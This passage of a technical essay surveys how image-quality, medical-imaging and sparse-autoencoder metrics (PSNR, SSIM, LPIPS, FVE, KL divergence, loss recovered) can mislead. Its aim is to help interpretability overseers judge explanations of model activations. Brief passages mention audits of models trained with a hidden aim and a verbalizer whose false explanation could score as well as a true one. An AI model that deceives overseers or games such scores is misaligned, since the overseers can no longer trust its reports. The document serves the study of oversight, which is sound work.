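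Of 12 super-resolution programs, RCAN had the highest PSNR, at 25.2 dB, but people gave the highest rating to ESRGAN, a GAN-based program that was second to last at 22.5 dB. By the Elo formula, ESRGAN's 79-point lead over RCAN in people's ratings means that they would prefer its image about 61% of the time. Researchers then adopted another measure, the Perceptual Index, which rewards natural-looking images. A later program, RankSRGAN, beat ESRGAN on that index, but people rated it lower.

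### The perception-distortion tradeoff

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) explained why more accurate outputs can be less realistic. They define distortion as the average dissimilarity between the output and the original, by any measure, and perceptual quality as how closely the outputs as a group follow the statistics of natural images. Perceptual quality determines how often the best possible judge could tell an output from a real photograph, and does not depend on how closely the output resembles the original.

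A damaged picture could usually have come from many different originals. Suppose a pixel in the original was equally likely to be 0 or 100. A program that always answers 50 has a squared error of 2,500. A program that picks 0 or 100 at random has an error of 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, for an average of 5,000. The program that answers 50 therefore scores better, even though the original pixel could not have been 50. In general, the answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the possible originals, weighted by their probabilities, and that average is usually blurred even when each original is sharp.

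The same happens with activations: in Lek and colleagues' example, the best guess after "horizontal" is neither left nor right.

Changing the measure does not remove the problem. A program scored only on whether its answer is exactly right does best by choosing the most likely original. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy pictures of handwritten digits mixed with blank squares. As they added noise, the most likely original was more and more often a blank, so the restored pictures contained far too many blanks. They proved that no distortion measure can reliably avoid unnatural outputs when the damage has destroyed information. Even if the best-scoring program gives natural-looking outputs for one set of images and one kind of damage, an arbitrarily small change to the images or the damage can make its outputs unnatural. If several programs tie for the best score, at least one gives unnatural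 outputs.

They describe the tradeoff with P(D), the smallest departure from natural statistics that any program can achieve with an average distortion of at most D. Raising D admits more programs and excludes none, so P(D) can only fall or stay level. For most ways of measuring the departure, the curve is also convex and therefore steepest where distortion is low, so a program that is already very accurate has to give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate.

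They also found a limit on how much squared error has to increase for the outputs to have the statistics of natural images. A program can draw its answer at random from the possible originals in proportion to their probabilities. Its outputs then have exactly those statistics, and its average squared error is twice the minimum, as with the 5,000 and 2,500 above. If the best possible FVE is 0.7, this program scores 0.4.

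Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution programs using six distortion measures, one of which compared neural network activations, and an automatic measure of realism. No program had both the lowest distortion and the highest realism, whichever distortion measure was used. Among the programs closest to the limit on achieving both, those with lower distortion produced less realistic images. Among weaker programs, the two could improve together, which may be why the conflict became obvious only once the software was good.

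*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) uses the proof to argue that any distortion measure, however much it is improved, will lead to artefacts on some data unless the compressed form allows a perfect copy, although the amount of conflict depends on the measure. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) adds the amount of compression as a third quantity in the tradeoff. For an interpretability tool, the amount of compression would correspond to the number of active latents or the length of the text.

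High realism is not enough either, because a program that ignored its input and returned an unrelated photograph would have perfect perceptual quality by this definition. The next section covers cases where convincing but invented detail could mislead a doctor.

### Invisible changes that reverse a score

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tried to fool metrics on easy cases. They took 12,227 examples from the collection used to train and test LPIPS, all cases where the raters had unanimously agreed on which of two copies was closer to the original. They computed how a small change to each pixel of the better copy would affect its score, and shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that made the score worse. They increased the shift until the metric ranked the better copy below the other.

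Attacks of this kind worked on every metric tested, both hand-designed and learned. In one example against LPIPS, the typical change to a pixel was about 2 levels out of 255, which was invisible. Another attack altered a single pixel and needed access only to the metric's output. Images made to attack LPIPS also worked against other metrics, so keeping a metric's design secret would offer limited protection.

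*R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that nearly imperceptible changes moved almost all the photographs in a test set past an LPIPS distance of 0.5 from their originals, a level at which people are supposed to see a difference. *LipSim* (2023) reports the same weakness in DreamSim, whose agreement with human choices fell by half after a tiny change to the reference image and to zero after a change four times as large. Both papers propose more robust versions of these metrics.

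In these attacks, an image that still looks good gets a bad score. The opposite error, a good score for an image that looks bad, is a bigger problem for anyone who trains software on a metric, because training rewards such images.

### Metrics as training targets

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) looked for this error directly in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. They began with a task that should be trivial. For each of 17 metrics, a computer started with either pure noise or a JPEG copy of a photograph and changed it step by step to improve its score against the original.

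The scores improved greatly for all 17, but optimising only some of the metrics recovered the original image. With many of the others, the final image looked worse than the starting one. The difference is whether a metric discards information. Metrics such as DISTS and multi-scale SSIM give the best possible score only to an exact copy. Many others first reduce the images to a smaller set of measurements, so very different images can get the same score. GMSD, for example, uses only how much the local errors vary across the image, so a large error that is the same everywhere gets the same score as no error.

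The main experiment used 11 metrics as training targets for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, super-resolution and compression. The researchers trained a network for each combination, 44 in all. They started from networks already trained on mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between pixels. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric also scored best on that metric, so the training had worked. Then 25 people compared the resulting images in pairs.

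As optimisation targets, LPIPS and DISTS gave the best results on three tasks, while mean absolute error and multi-scale SSIM gave the best results on denoising. Many metrics that had predicted human ratings well gave worse results than mean absolute error, the simplest of the 11. Multi-scale SSIM predicts ratings far better than mean absolute error does, but it was not a significantly better target on any task.

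The researchers also checked how often each metric agreed with people's choices between the new images. The table compares this agreement with each metric's rank correlation on TID2013.

| Metric | TID2013 | Noise removal | Blur removal | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.90 | 51.8% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| FSIM | 0.85 | 52.2% | 49.0% | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| DISTS | 0.83 | 60.2% | 79.0% | 70.4% | 83.3% |
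| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.80 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | 65.7% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 83.4% |

A metric's correlation on TID2013 was a poor guide to whether it would make a good training target. Of the ten metrics for which Ding and colleagues report this correlation, VSI had the highest, but it did little better than guessing on the new images. LPIPS, which had one of the lowest, was among the most reliable on those images.

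The faults in the images reflected how each metric works. VSI, FSIM and GMSD rely heavily on local changes in brightness, and networks trained on them produced rippled edges with much the same local brightness changes as the original. Training on mean absolute error or multi-scale SSIM led to blur, much as squared error does. Training on LPIPS or DISTS preserved fine detail but sometimes left noise in smooth areas, where it could pass for texture.

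Agreement with human ratings on a test collection shows how a metric behaves on the kinds of image in that collection. Training searches a far larger range of images and moves towards whatever scores well, including kinds the test left out. A metric can therefore be accurate on almost every image that people have rated and still fail as a training target, because optimisation finds the images it scores wrongly. Ding and colleagues conclude that metrics that discard information can still be used to monitor quality, but only in a limited and well-controlled range of cases.

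In 2008, Wang and Simoncelli turned this search into a test called the maximum differentiation competition. A computer changes an image to raise or lower one metric's score as far as possible while holding another's constant, and people then look at the results. The boat pictures in the previous section came from a search of this kind. Images found this way can be so unnatural that a metric's failure on them is weak evidence of how it performs in practice, so Ding and colleagues used the outputs of trained networks instead. But Gu and colleagues ran a similar search that started from a realistic ESRGAN output and held its PSNR constant. The images that scored best on LPIPS and DISTS still had serious artefacts, so even the two most successful targets fail when optimised far enough.

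Later work supports the distinction between measuring and training. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built six metrics modelled on DISTS, one of them using a network with random weights. The random metric agreed least with human ratings on every benchmark they used. As the only training target for super-resolution, however, it produced images with an average quality score of 58.0, higher than four of the five trained metrics (42.0 to 57.9) and close to the best (59.4). When they added a discriminator, the random metric came last at 55.7, while the others all scored about 62. The quality scores came from four automatic metrics, not human ratings, so the exact order is uncertain.

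Metrics based on a careful model of human vision can also fail when they are optimised. ColorVideoVDP had the highest score in the stripe-detection test of Hammou and colleagues, but *HoOPOE* (2026) reports that optimising holograms for it produced images that could be visibly degraded despite their high predicted quality.

FVE has one of the properties that Ding and colleagues recommend for a training target, because only an exact copy of every activation scores 1. But this property constrains only the rebuilt activation, and an overseer reads the text or latents it was rebuilt from. A reconstructor may turn a true explanation and a false one into the same vector, just as some image metrics give a good picture and a bad one the same score. Both explanations then get the same FVE, so training on it does not push the verbalizer towards the true one.

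## Image quality when the viewer has a task

In most of the tests so far, people judged how good an image looked or how close it came to an original. A radiologist looks at a scan to answer a question, such as whether a patient has a tumour. The answer may depend on a small, faint patch, and a copy can lose that patch while matching the original almost everywhere else. Medical physicists therefore also grade images by how well someone can answer such questions with them. An overseer is in the radiologist's position, because a copy of an activation is useful only if it helps answer a question about the model.

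### Specifying the task

Barrett, Myers and colleagues (2015), in *Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose*, review the theory of task-based assessment, which measures image quality by how well a given observer performs a given task. To carry out such an assessment, according to Jha, Myers and colleagues (2021), in *Objective task-based evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical imaging methods*, a researcher has to specify four things:

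- the task, such as detecting a lesion or measuring its volume
- the patients and the scanning procedure
- the observer, meaning the person or program that extracts the answer from the images
- the figure of merit, a number that expresses how well the observer did.

For detection tasks, researchers usually measure image quality by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The observer rates how likely each image is to contain a lesion, and the researcher counts every image rated above some cut-off as a positive. Lowering the cut-off catches more lesions but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of lesions caught against the share of healthy images wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. It equals the chance that the observer rates a random image with a lesion above a random image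 without one.

The same scanner can do well on one task and badly on another. *Assessment of task-based image quality for abdominal CT protocols* reports tests of 12 CT scanners on artificial abdomens. For liver lesions 8 mm wide, the average AUC passed 0.95 at a radiation dose of 11 milligray. For 5 mm lesions, it was not high even at 20 milligray. For kidney stones, which stand out much more, the AUC was nearly perfect at the lowest dose tested, 2 milligray.

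### Model observers

Studies with radiologists are too expensive to repeat for every scanner or software design, as *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) explains. Researchers often use a model observer instead, which is a program that performs the task. An ideal observer makes the best possible use of the image and sets an upper limit on human performance. A channelized Hotelling observer is designed to do about as well as a person. *Task-based quantification of image quality using a model observer in abdominal CT* (Racine, Ryckx and colleagues, 2018) used one to compare 68 CT systems on the same liver-lesion task.

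The Hotelling observer first passes the image through a few filters, called channels, which respond to details of different coarseness. This reduces the image to a short list of numbers, v. From many examples, the program learns Δv, the average difference between the lists for images with and without a defect, and K, the covariance matrix that describes how the lists vary for other reasons. Its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is given by

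SNR² = Δvᵀ K⁻¹ Δv

and a higher SNR means a higher AUC. If one rotates the axes so that the numbers no longer correlate, this becomes

SNR² = Σ αₘ² / λₘ

where αₘ is the average change that the defect causes along axis m, and λₘ is the variance along that axis. Like the Mahalanobis distance in the previous section, this formula divides by variance, but it counts only the difference between having a defect and not having one. A change that has nothing to do with the defect makes no contribution to α, however large it is.

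### Cleaner heart scans, no better detection

A cardiac SPECT scan shows how much of a radioactive tracer each part of the heart muscle has absorbed. Areas with poor blood flow absorb less. A smaller dose of tracer exposes the patient to less radiation but makes the image noisier, so researchers train neural networks to remove the noise.

In *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) tested this on 4,800 simulated patients, half of them with a defect. They simulated scans at 5% to 20% of the normal dose and trained networks to predict the normal-dose image by minimizing squared error. Denoising significantly improved both root mean squared error and SSIM at every dose and for all four types of defect. But it did not significantly improve a Hotelling observer's AUC in any of these cases. In some images the network had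 erased a real defect visible before denoising, and in others it had created a defect in a healthy heart.

The SNR formula shows how this can happen. Denoising reduced the variances λ, which helps detection, but it also reduced the defect's average effect α, which makes detection harder. If denoising halves both the defect's contrast and the noise's standard deviation, the SNR stays the same although the image looks much cleaner. In this study the SNR fell, probably because minimizing squared error leads the network to average over possible images. If a dark patch could be either a defect or noise, the network shows it fainter than a real defect would be.

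The patients were simulated and the observer knew where to look for the defect, so the result may not hold in every clinic. Not all denoisers fail in this way. *DEMIST* (2023) reports that defect detection improved when the training objective included a term for the detection task. This denoiser had nearly the same root mean squared error and SSIM as one trained without that term, so these scores would not have shown which was more useful.

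Yu and colleagues also point out that no processing can improve an ideal observer's performance, because processing adds no information about the patient. It can only help observers who use the image imperfectly, such as people. Similarly, an explanation contains no more information about an activation than the activation itself, but it is valuable because a person can use it. A test that replaces the person with a trained reconstructor may therefore miss this benefit.

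### The fastMRI challenges

An MRI scanner collects its data line by line. Skipping lines makes the scan faster, but software then has to fill the gaps. In the fastMRI challenges, organised by researchers at New York University and Facebook, teams received a quarter or an eighth of the data from real scans and tried to recover the image the full data would give. The organisers used SSIM scores to select the finalists, and radiologists then chose the winners.

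The 2019 challenge used knee scans. Knoll, Murrell and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition*, report that seven radiologists ranked the finalists by overall image quality. In two of the three tracks they had a clear favourite, which also had the highest SSIM. In the other, the finalists' SSIM scores were within 0.001 of each other and the radiologists disagreed: three of them ranked one entry first and the other four ranked it last. PSNR was less reliable. In the track for simplified single-coil data, it nearly reversed the radiologists' order:

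| Radiologists' average rank (1 is best) | SSIM | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 0.754 | 32.55 |
| 2.57 | 0.750 | 32.48 |
| 2.71 | 0.751 | 32.67 |
| 3.43 | 0.751 | 32.76 |

However, in the main track that used a quarter of the data, a small bone spur was missing from all four finalists' images. With an eighth of the data, none of the finalists' images clearly showed a torn meniscus (a cartilage pad in the knee). Knoll and colleagues note that any method might have lost the spur with a quarter of the data, and that the radiologists were giving a subjective impression of quality rather than making diagnoses. SSIM therefore agreed with experts about how the images looked, but that did not establish whether the images were good enough for diagnosis.

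In 2020, the organisers changed the question and asked six radiologists to rank brain scans by how well they showed the disease or injury (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*). In 16 of 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best rating. The radiologists reversed the SSIM order of second and third place in two tracks, but the finalists' average SSIM scores in those tracks differed by at most 0.002.

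This is good evidence that SSIM can pick out the most useful reconstruction, but the radiologists saw only entries with a high SSIM, so they could not have found a useful one among those excluded for a low score. SSIM also penalised some differences that did not matter. One team made the air around the head almost perfectly black, which lowered its SSIM by about 0.3 because the reference images had noise there, although the team would have missed the final anyway. A team in the previous year had trained a separate model just to put such noise back.

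More seriously, some images with high SSIM scores contained invented anatomy. One showed a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another had a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Some models also made an abnormality look like a normal groove or vessel. Muckley and colleagues called such features unacceptable but knew of no automatic way to measure them at the time.

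### Counting false and missing structures

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have since developed one. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, compare small patches of a restored image with the same patches of a reference. They measure how well the two versions correlate in coarse, medium and fine detail. Fine detail nearly always differs because of noise, but if the correlation already breaks down at medium detail, the method flags the patch as a possible hallucination. The researchers set the threshold using examples they had marked by hand.

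The researchers applied the method to software that enlarges low-resolution CT images. The table gives results for 188 images from one patient. The researchers had made these images sharper than the training images to stress-test the software.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard interpolation | 32.86 | 0.818 | 39.0% |
| First neural network | 33.72 | 0.860 | 6.5% |
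| Second neural network | 36.05 | 0.878 | 7.5% |

The second network beat the first on both standard scores but had 901 flagged patches instead of 787. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may be false alarms. Even so, the size of a PSNR gain was a poor guide to the change in flagged patches. Flagged patches fell sixfold when the first network improved on interpolation by less than 1 dB, then rose slightly when the second network added more than 2 dB. The errors included one loop of bowel that appeared as two, and fat that looked like air. The second error could mislead radiologists, who learn to look for even small amounts of air in the wrong place.

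van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, measured the effect on cancer detection. They discarded three quarters of the data from prostate scans, rebuilt the images with a neural network and gave them to a program that detects likely cancers. On 306 test cases, the network raised SSIM from 0.68 to 0.78 compared with simple reconstruction. The detection score, an area under a curve of lesions found against false alarms per patient, rose only from 1.29 to 1.33, which was not a significant change. With the full data it was 1.58. At a setting that caught 84% of patients with likely cancer, the share of other patients wrongly flagged rose from 25% with full scans to 46% with rebuilt ones.

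The detector had learned only from full scans. The researchers chose this because radiologists do not retrain for each new technique either. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the detector's unfamiliarity with rebuilt scans instead of lost information. An experienced radiologist who compared 30 cases showed only low to moderate agreement with the detector about which rebuilt scans had changed.

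### When general scores predict usefulness

Kc and colleagues conclude that PSNR and SSIM are inconsistent with hallucinations, but their own MRI data show closer agreement than this suggests. They compared five reconstructions, which varied in method and amount of data. PSNR ranked them in almost the same order as the share of flagged patches did, and the only two that swapped places were nearly tied on both measures. Most of the differences came from using less and less data with one simple method. This fits the earlier finding that squared error works best when images differ in the amount of one kind of damage. Kc and colleagues also recommend PSNR and SSIM for visible errors from simple, linear methods.

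Better-looking images can also be more useful. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* reports that a newer reconstruction method raised three readers' average detection score from 0.797 to 0.842. *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2*-Weighted Images* found a similar gain for tiny bleeds in the brain, from 0.645 to 0.690. Image quality also improved in both studies. A general image-quality score is a reasonable first filter, especially when differences are large, but it cannot replace testing the task itself when the leading methods score about the same or make different kinds of error.

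### The scanners that changed numbers

An error is most dangerous when the copy shows no sign of it. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, David Kriesel describes a building plan that he and his colleagues scanned in July 2013. They noticed that one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. The digits were sharp and neatly placed, but several were wrong. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that one figure changed from 21.11 to 14.13. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which someone noticed only because the numbers should have been in ascending order.

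The errors came from the way the machines compressed pages into an image format called JBIG2. The software cut the page into small pieces, grouped pieces that looked alike, and stored one piece from each group to replace the others. If it grouped a 6 with an 8 and stored the 8, the page showed a perfect 8 where the 6 had been. A lossless version of the method also stores the differences between each piece and its replacement, which would have corrected the error, but Xerox's software seems to have left this step out. Kriesel stresses that the fault lay in how Xerox encoded the pages, not in the JBIG2 format.

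Xerox first recommended a higher quality setting, but Kriesel reproduced the errors at that setting too. The company then confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could affect every compression setting. Kriesel estimates that hundreds of thousands of machines had the bug. A software patch removed the substitution step, but it could not repair old scans, because the files no longer contained the information that had been on the paper.

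A rough calculation shows how little such a mistake affects squared error. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels. Suppose changing a 6 into an 8 turns 50 of them from white to black. The MSE is then about 0.37 and the PSNR about 52 dB, far above the 30 to 40 dB that usually counts as decent. Changing every pixel by one grey level would be invisible and leave every number readable, but its MSE would be 1, nearly three times as high.

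If the scanner had blurred the digit instead, a reader would have known to check the original. Text explanations of activations have the same weakness as the Xerox scans, because a language model can write a wrong claim as fluently as a right one.

### Measuring whether the meaning arrived

Telecommunications engineers now face a similar choice of scores. A semantic communication system tries to deliver the meaning of a message, or whatever the receiver needs for a task, without necessarily reproducing every word or pixel. In *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) survey ways to evaluate such systems and conclude that no single measure is enough. They argue that rebuilding the source, preserving its meaning and completing the receiver's task are different goals, and that each needs its own measures. They write that keeping an image's relevant content may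 matter more than reproducing its exact pixels.

The difference is easy to see in text. BLEU, a common score for comparing sentences, counts the words and short phrases that two sentences share. Tavakolian and colleagues note that it can penalise a valid paraphrase. It can also reward a serious error. If the original is "the scan shows no tumour", the false sentence "the scan shows a tumour" shares four of its five words with it, while the paraphrase "there is no tumour in this image" shares only two of its seven.

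The survey lists the lack of a standard ground truth for meaning among the field's open problems. Yu and colleagues could measure detection because they had put the defects into their simulated patients, so they knew the right answers. Audits of models deliberately trained to have a hidden aim, like the audit in the first section, give interpretability researchers a similar check.

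## Closeness in activation space and effect on the model

A model's later layers use activations from earlier layers to predict the next token. Researchers can therefore test a reconstruction by substituting it for the original activation, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much the predictions change. They use this change as a check on squared error and as a score in its own right.

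### Why equal errors have unequal effects

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Write pᵢ for the probability of token i when the model runs normally, and qᵢ for its probability when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The KL divergence measures how far the predictions have moved:

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. If e is the error (the reconstruction minus the original) and e is small, then

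KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe

*A guide to choosing data compression methods for cosmological inference* (2026) derives the general version of this formula by expanding KL around an error of zero. KL is at its minimum there, so its slope is zero and the first remaining term is the squared one. Papers differ on whether p or q comes first in the definition, but *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that the order makes no difference for small errors.

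G is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction of error. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write it as

G = JᵀΣJ, with Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ

J describes how a small change in each coordinate of the activation changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Σ is the Fisher information matrix of the predictions, and G is called its pullback because it uses J to express Σ in terms of the activation. Multiplying out the formula shows that eᵀGe is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. An error that raises all logits equally therefore has no effect, and one that changes only the logits of very unlikely tokens has almost none.

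Suppose an activation has two directions and G = diag(0.01, 4). An error of length 0.1 in the first direction gives a KL of ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005. An error of the same length in the second gives ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02, 400 times as much. If the model gave two tokens a probability of 50% each, the first error would move one of them to 50.5%, and the second would move it to 60%. The squared error is 0.01 in both cases, just as Wang and Bovik's altered photographs had equal MSE but looked very different.

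Squared error gives the right ranking only if G weights all directions equally. Zaher and colleagues describe this mismatch but do not compute G in their experiments. G differs from one activation to the next, so most researchers run the model with the reconstruction and measure the KL divergence.

### SAE errors and random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee ran a direct test on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later repeated it in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Gurnee used SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. For each activation, he took the SAE's reconstruction and drew a random vector at the same distance from the original activation, so both had the same MSE.

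Gurnee substituted each kind of vector at every position in about 2 million tokens of text, one layer at a time. On average, the SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. They also raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the actual next token, two to four times as much as the random vectors did.

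Gurnee then checked some simple explanations. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original vectors, but shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect, so the problem lay in the direction of the errors. He also tested whether SAE errors at neighbouring tokens reinforce each other while random errors cancel out. When he replaced the activation at only one token, the SAE reconstruction still changed the prediction there more than twice as much as a random error did. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Their errors had 0.9 to 1.7 times the effect of random errors.

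Gurnee also compared the reconstructions of single activations with 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Some reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random vector, while others did far more.

### A fairer baseline

SAE errors could look unusually harmful in these results even if there were nothing unusual about them, because they were compared with random errors. A random error spreads evenly over all directions, and a model may use some directions much more than others. GPT-2 small's activations, for example, have 768 dimensions. If the model's predictions depended on only half of them, half of a random error's squared length would, on average, lie in directions with no effect. An SAE is trained on real activations, so its errors probably lie mostly in directions that the model uses.

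Lee and Heimersheim tested this with two better baselines. In the first, they moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations from other passages. In the second, they used the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Earlier work had moved the original activation straight towards another activation, which they avoided because it partly subtracts the original and so exaggerates the effect.

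At equal distance, the changes in predictions from both baselines were generally much closer in size to those from the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, the SAEs and the random pairs gave nearly the same average KL. The match varied a lot between layers, so uneven use of the space explains much of Gurnee's gap but perhaps not all. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions.

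The reply weakens the claim that SAE errors are peculiar, but squared error is still a poor measure of how much an error affects the model. In the repeated experiment, an SAE's error still did much more harm than a random error of the same length. An overseer who knows only the fraction of variance explained (FVE) cannot tell which kind of error a tool makes.

Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened the errors in steps, up to 101 units, which is more than the average distance between two activations at that layer (about 82). The predictions barely changed at first, and then KL rose roughly in a straight line. The formula with G gives a curve that steepens steadily from the start, so its estimates for large errors can be wrong.

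### When one direction dominates the score

Uneven use of activation space can also distort FVE itself. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few tokens. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

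total unexplained = w × (unexplained along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all their error came from the other directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, those directions together made up about 1/890 of the variance. The SAEs left 33% of this unexplained, but that was only 0.33/890, or about 0.0004, of the total variance, so they still scored a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.9996.

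Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error in the other directions by 34%. In the models with a strongly dominant direction, it reduced the damage to predictions by up to 44%.

This makes it risky to compare FVE between models. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports on SAEs with eight active latents, trained on two Pythia models. FVE was 0.81 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.96 for the 410-million-parameter model, but substituting the reconstructions raised the loss by 66% in the smaller model and 77% in the larger. The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance, so its reconstruction error was a smaller fraction of the variance even though it was larger in absolute terms.

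The difference in loss was within the margin of error, and short training may have caused some of it. When the author trained SAEs with 32 active latents on ten times as much text, the reconstructions did slightly less harm in the larger model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that larger models are harder to reconstruct, but better evidence that a rise in FVE from one model to another need not mean a better reconstruction.

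### The dark matter of SAEs

If the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect, it helps to know what the error contains. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, which they call dark matter. They recorded the SAEs' error vectors for about 247,000 activations from each of several models. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 of these activations to predict the error from the original activation, then tested it on the rest.

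The linear error is the part of the error that this map predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. On average, about half of the error was linear, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. This surprised the researchers because it implies that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions.

Widening an SAE while keeping the number of active latents fixed reduced the linear error but, in the middle layers, left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. At layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve levels off with 18.6% of the variance unexplained as the SAE widens, and 12.2% of the variance is nonlinear error. Both figures assume that the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

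Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well, and its latents were harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. But when they added each part back to the reconstruction and ran the model, the nonlinear part still contributed to the increase in loss, and each part's share of the increase was roughly proportional to its size.

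An overseer can expect a larger SAE to recover some of what a smaller one missed, but probably not all of it. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a larger SAE may not help much with a passage that a smaller one already handled badly.

### Loss recovered

A behavioural score avoids some of these problems by measuring the model's predictions directly. The most common one is based on the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large text.

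Researchers measure this loss three times: with the original activations (L_original), with the reconstructions (L_reconstructed), and with the activations deleted, usually by setting them to zero (L_deleted). Deletion causes a loss increase of L_deleted − L_original, and the reconstruction causes an increase of L_reconstructed − L_original. Loss recovered is the share of the damage from deletion that the reconstruction avoids:

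loss recovered = 1 − (L_reconstructed − L_original) / (L_deleted − L_original)

A score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and a score of 0 means it predicts no better than if the activation were deleted.

Suppose the losses are 2 for the original model, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with the activations deleted. Loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or 91%. But the rise from 2 to 3 means the model predicts much less well. The typical (geometric mean) probability it gives to the correct token falls from e⁻² = 13.5% to e⁻³ = 5.0%.

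The score looks good because the baseline is easy to beat. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. Deleting the residual stream gives a loss of 13, which is worse than assigning equal probabilities, because the later layers receive an input unlike any they received in training.

Other conventions can give very different numbers for the same damage. *Your SAE looks solved* divides the rise in loss by the original loss instead, and on that scale the example above scores 50%. A percentage of loss recovered means little unless the paper also reports the losses and the deletion method.

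### Converting loss into training compute

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when they substituted its reconstructions into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. They propose the compute figure as a more natural measure of quality.

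The conversion uses the fact that loss falls predictably as developers spend more compute on training. One finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reconstructed loss, and divides it by the amount that the original model used. Take an invented curve on which a model's loss is

L = 2 × (share of the original compute)^(−0.05)

With a tenth of the compute, the loss is about 2.24. If deletion gives a loss of 13, this counts as 97.8% of the loss recovered, even though 90% of the compute is in effect gone. A loss of 3, as in the example above, corresponds to (3/2)^(−20), or 0.03%, of the compute. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a small drop in loss recovered can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute.

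This flatness also makes the conversion sensitive to the exponent. Changing the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 changes the result from 0.03% to 0.12%. Fitting the curve requires the losses of several similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which outsiders rarely have. The comparison with a less-trained model is also imperfect, because a model with a faulty activation may lose one ability entirely and do most other things as well as before, whereas a model trained with less compute would probably be weaker across the board.

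A tool with a low score on this scale may still be useful, because an investigator may need only a few latents to answer a question and can read them while leaving the original activation in place. The conversion is most useful as a warning against interpreting 98% as "almost everything".

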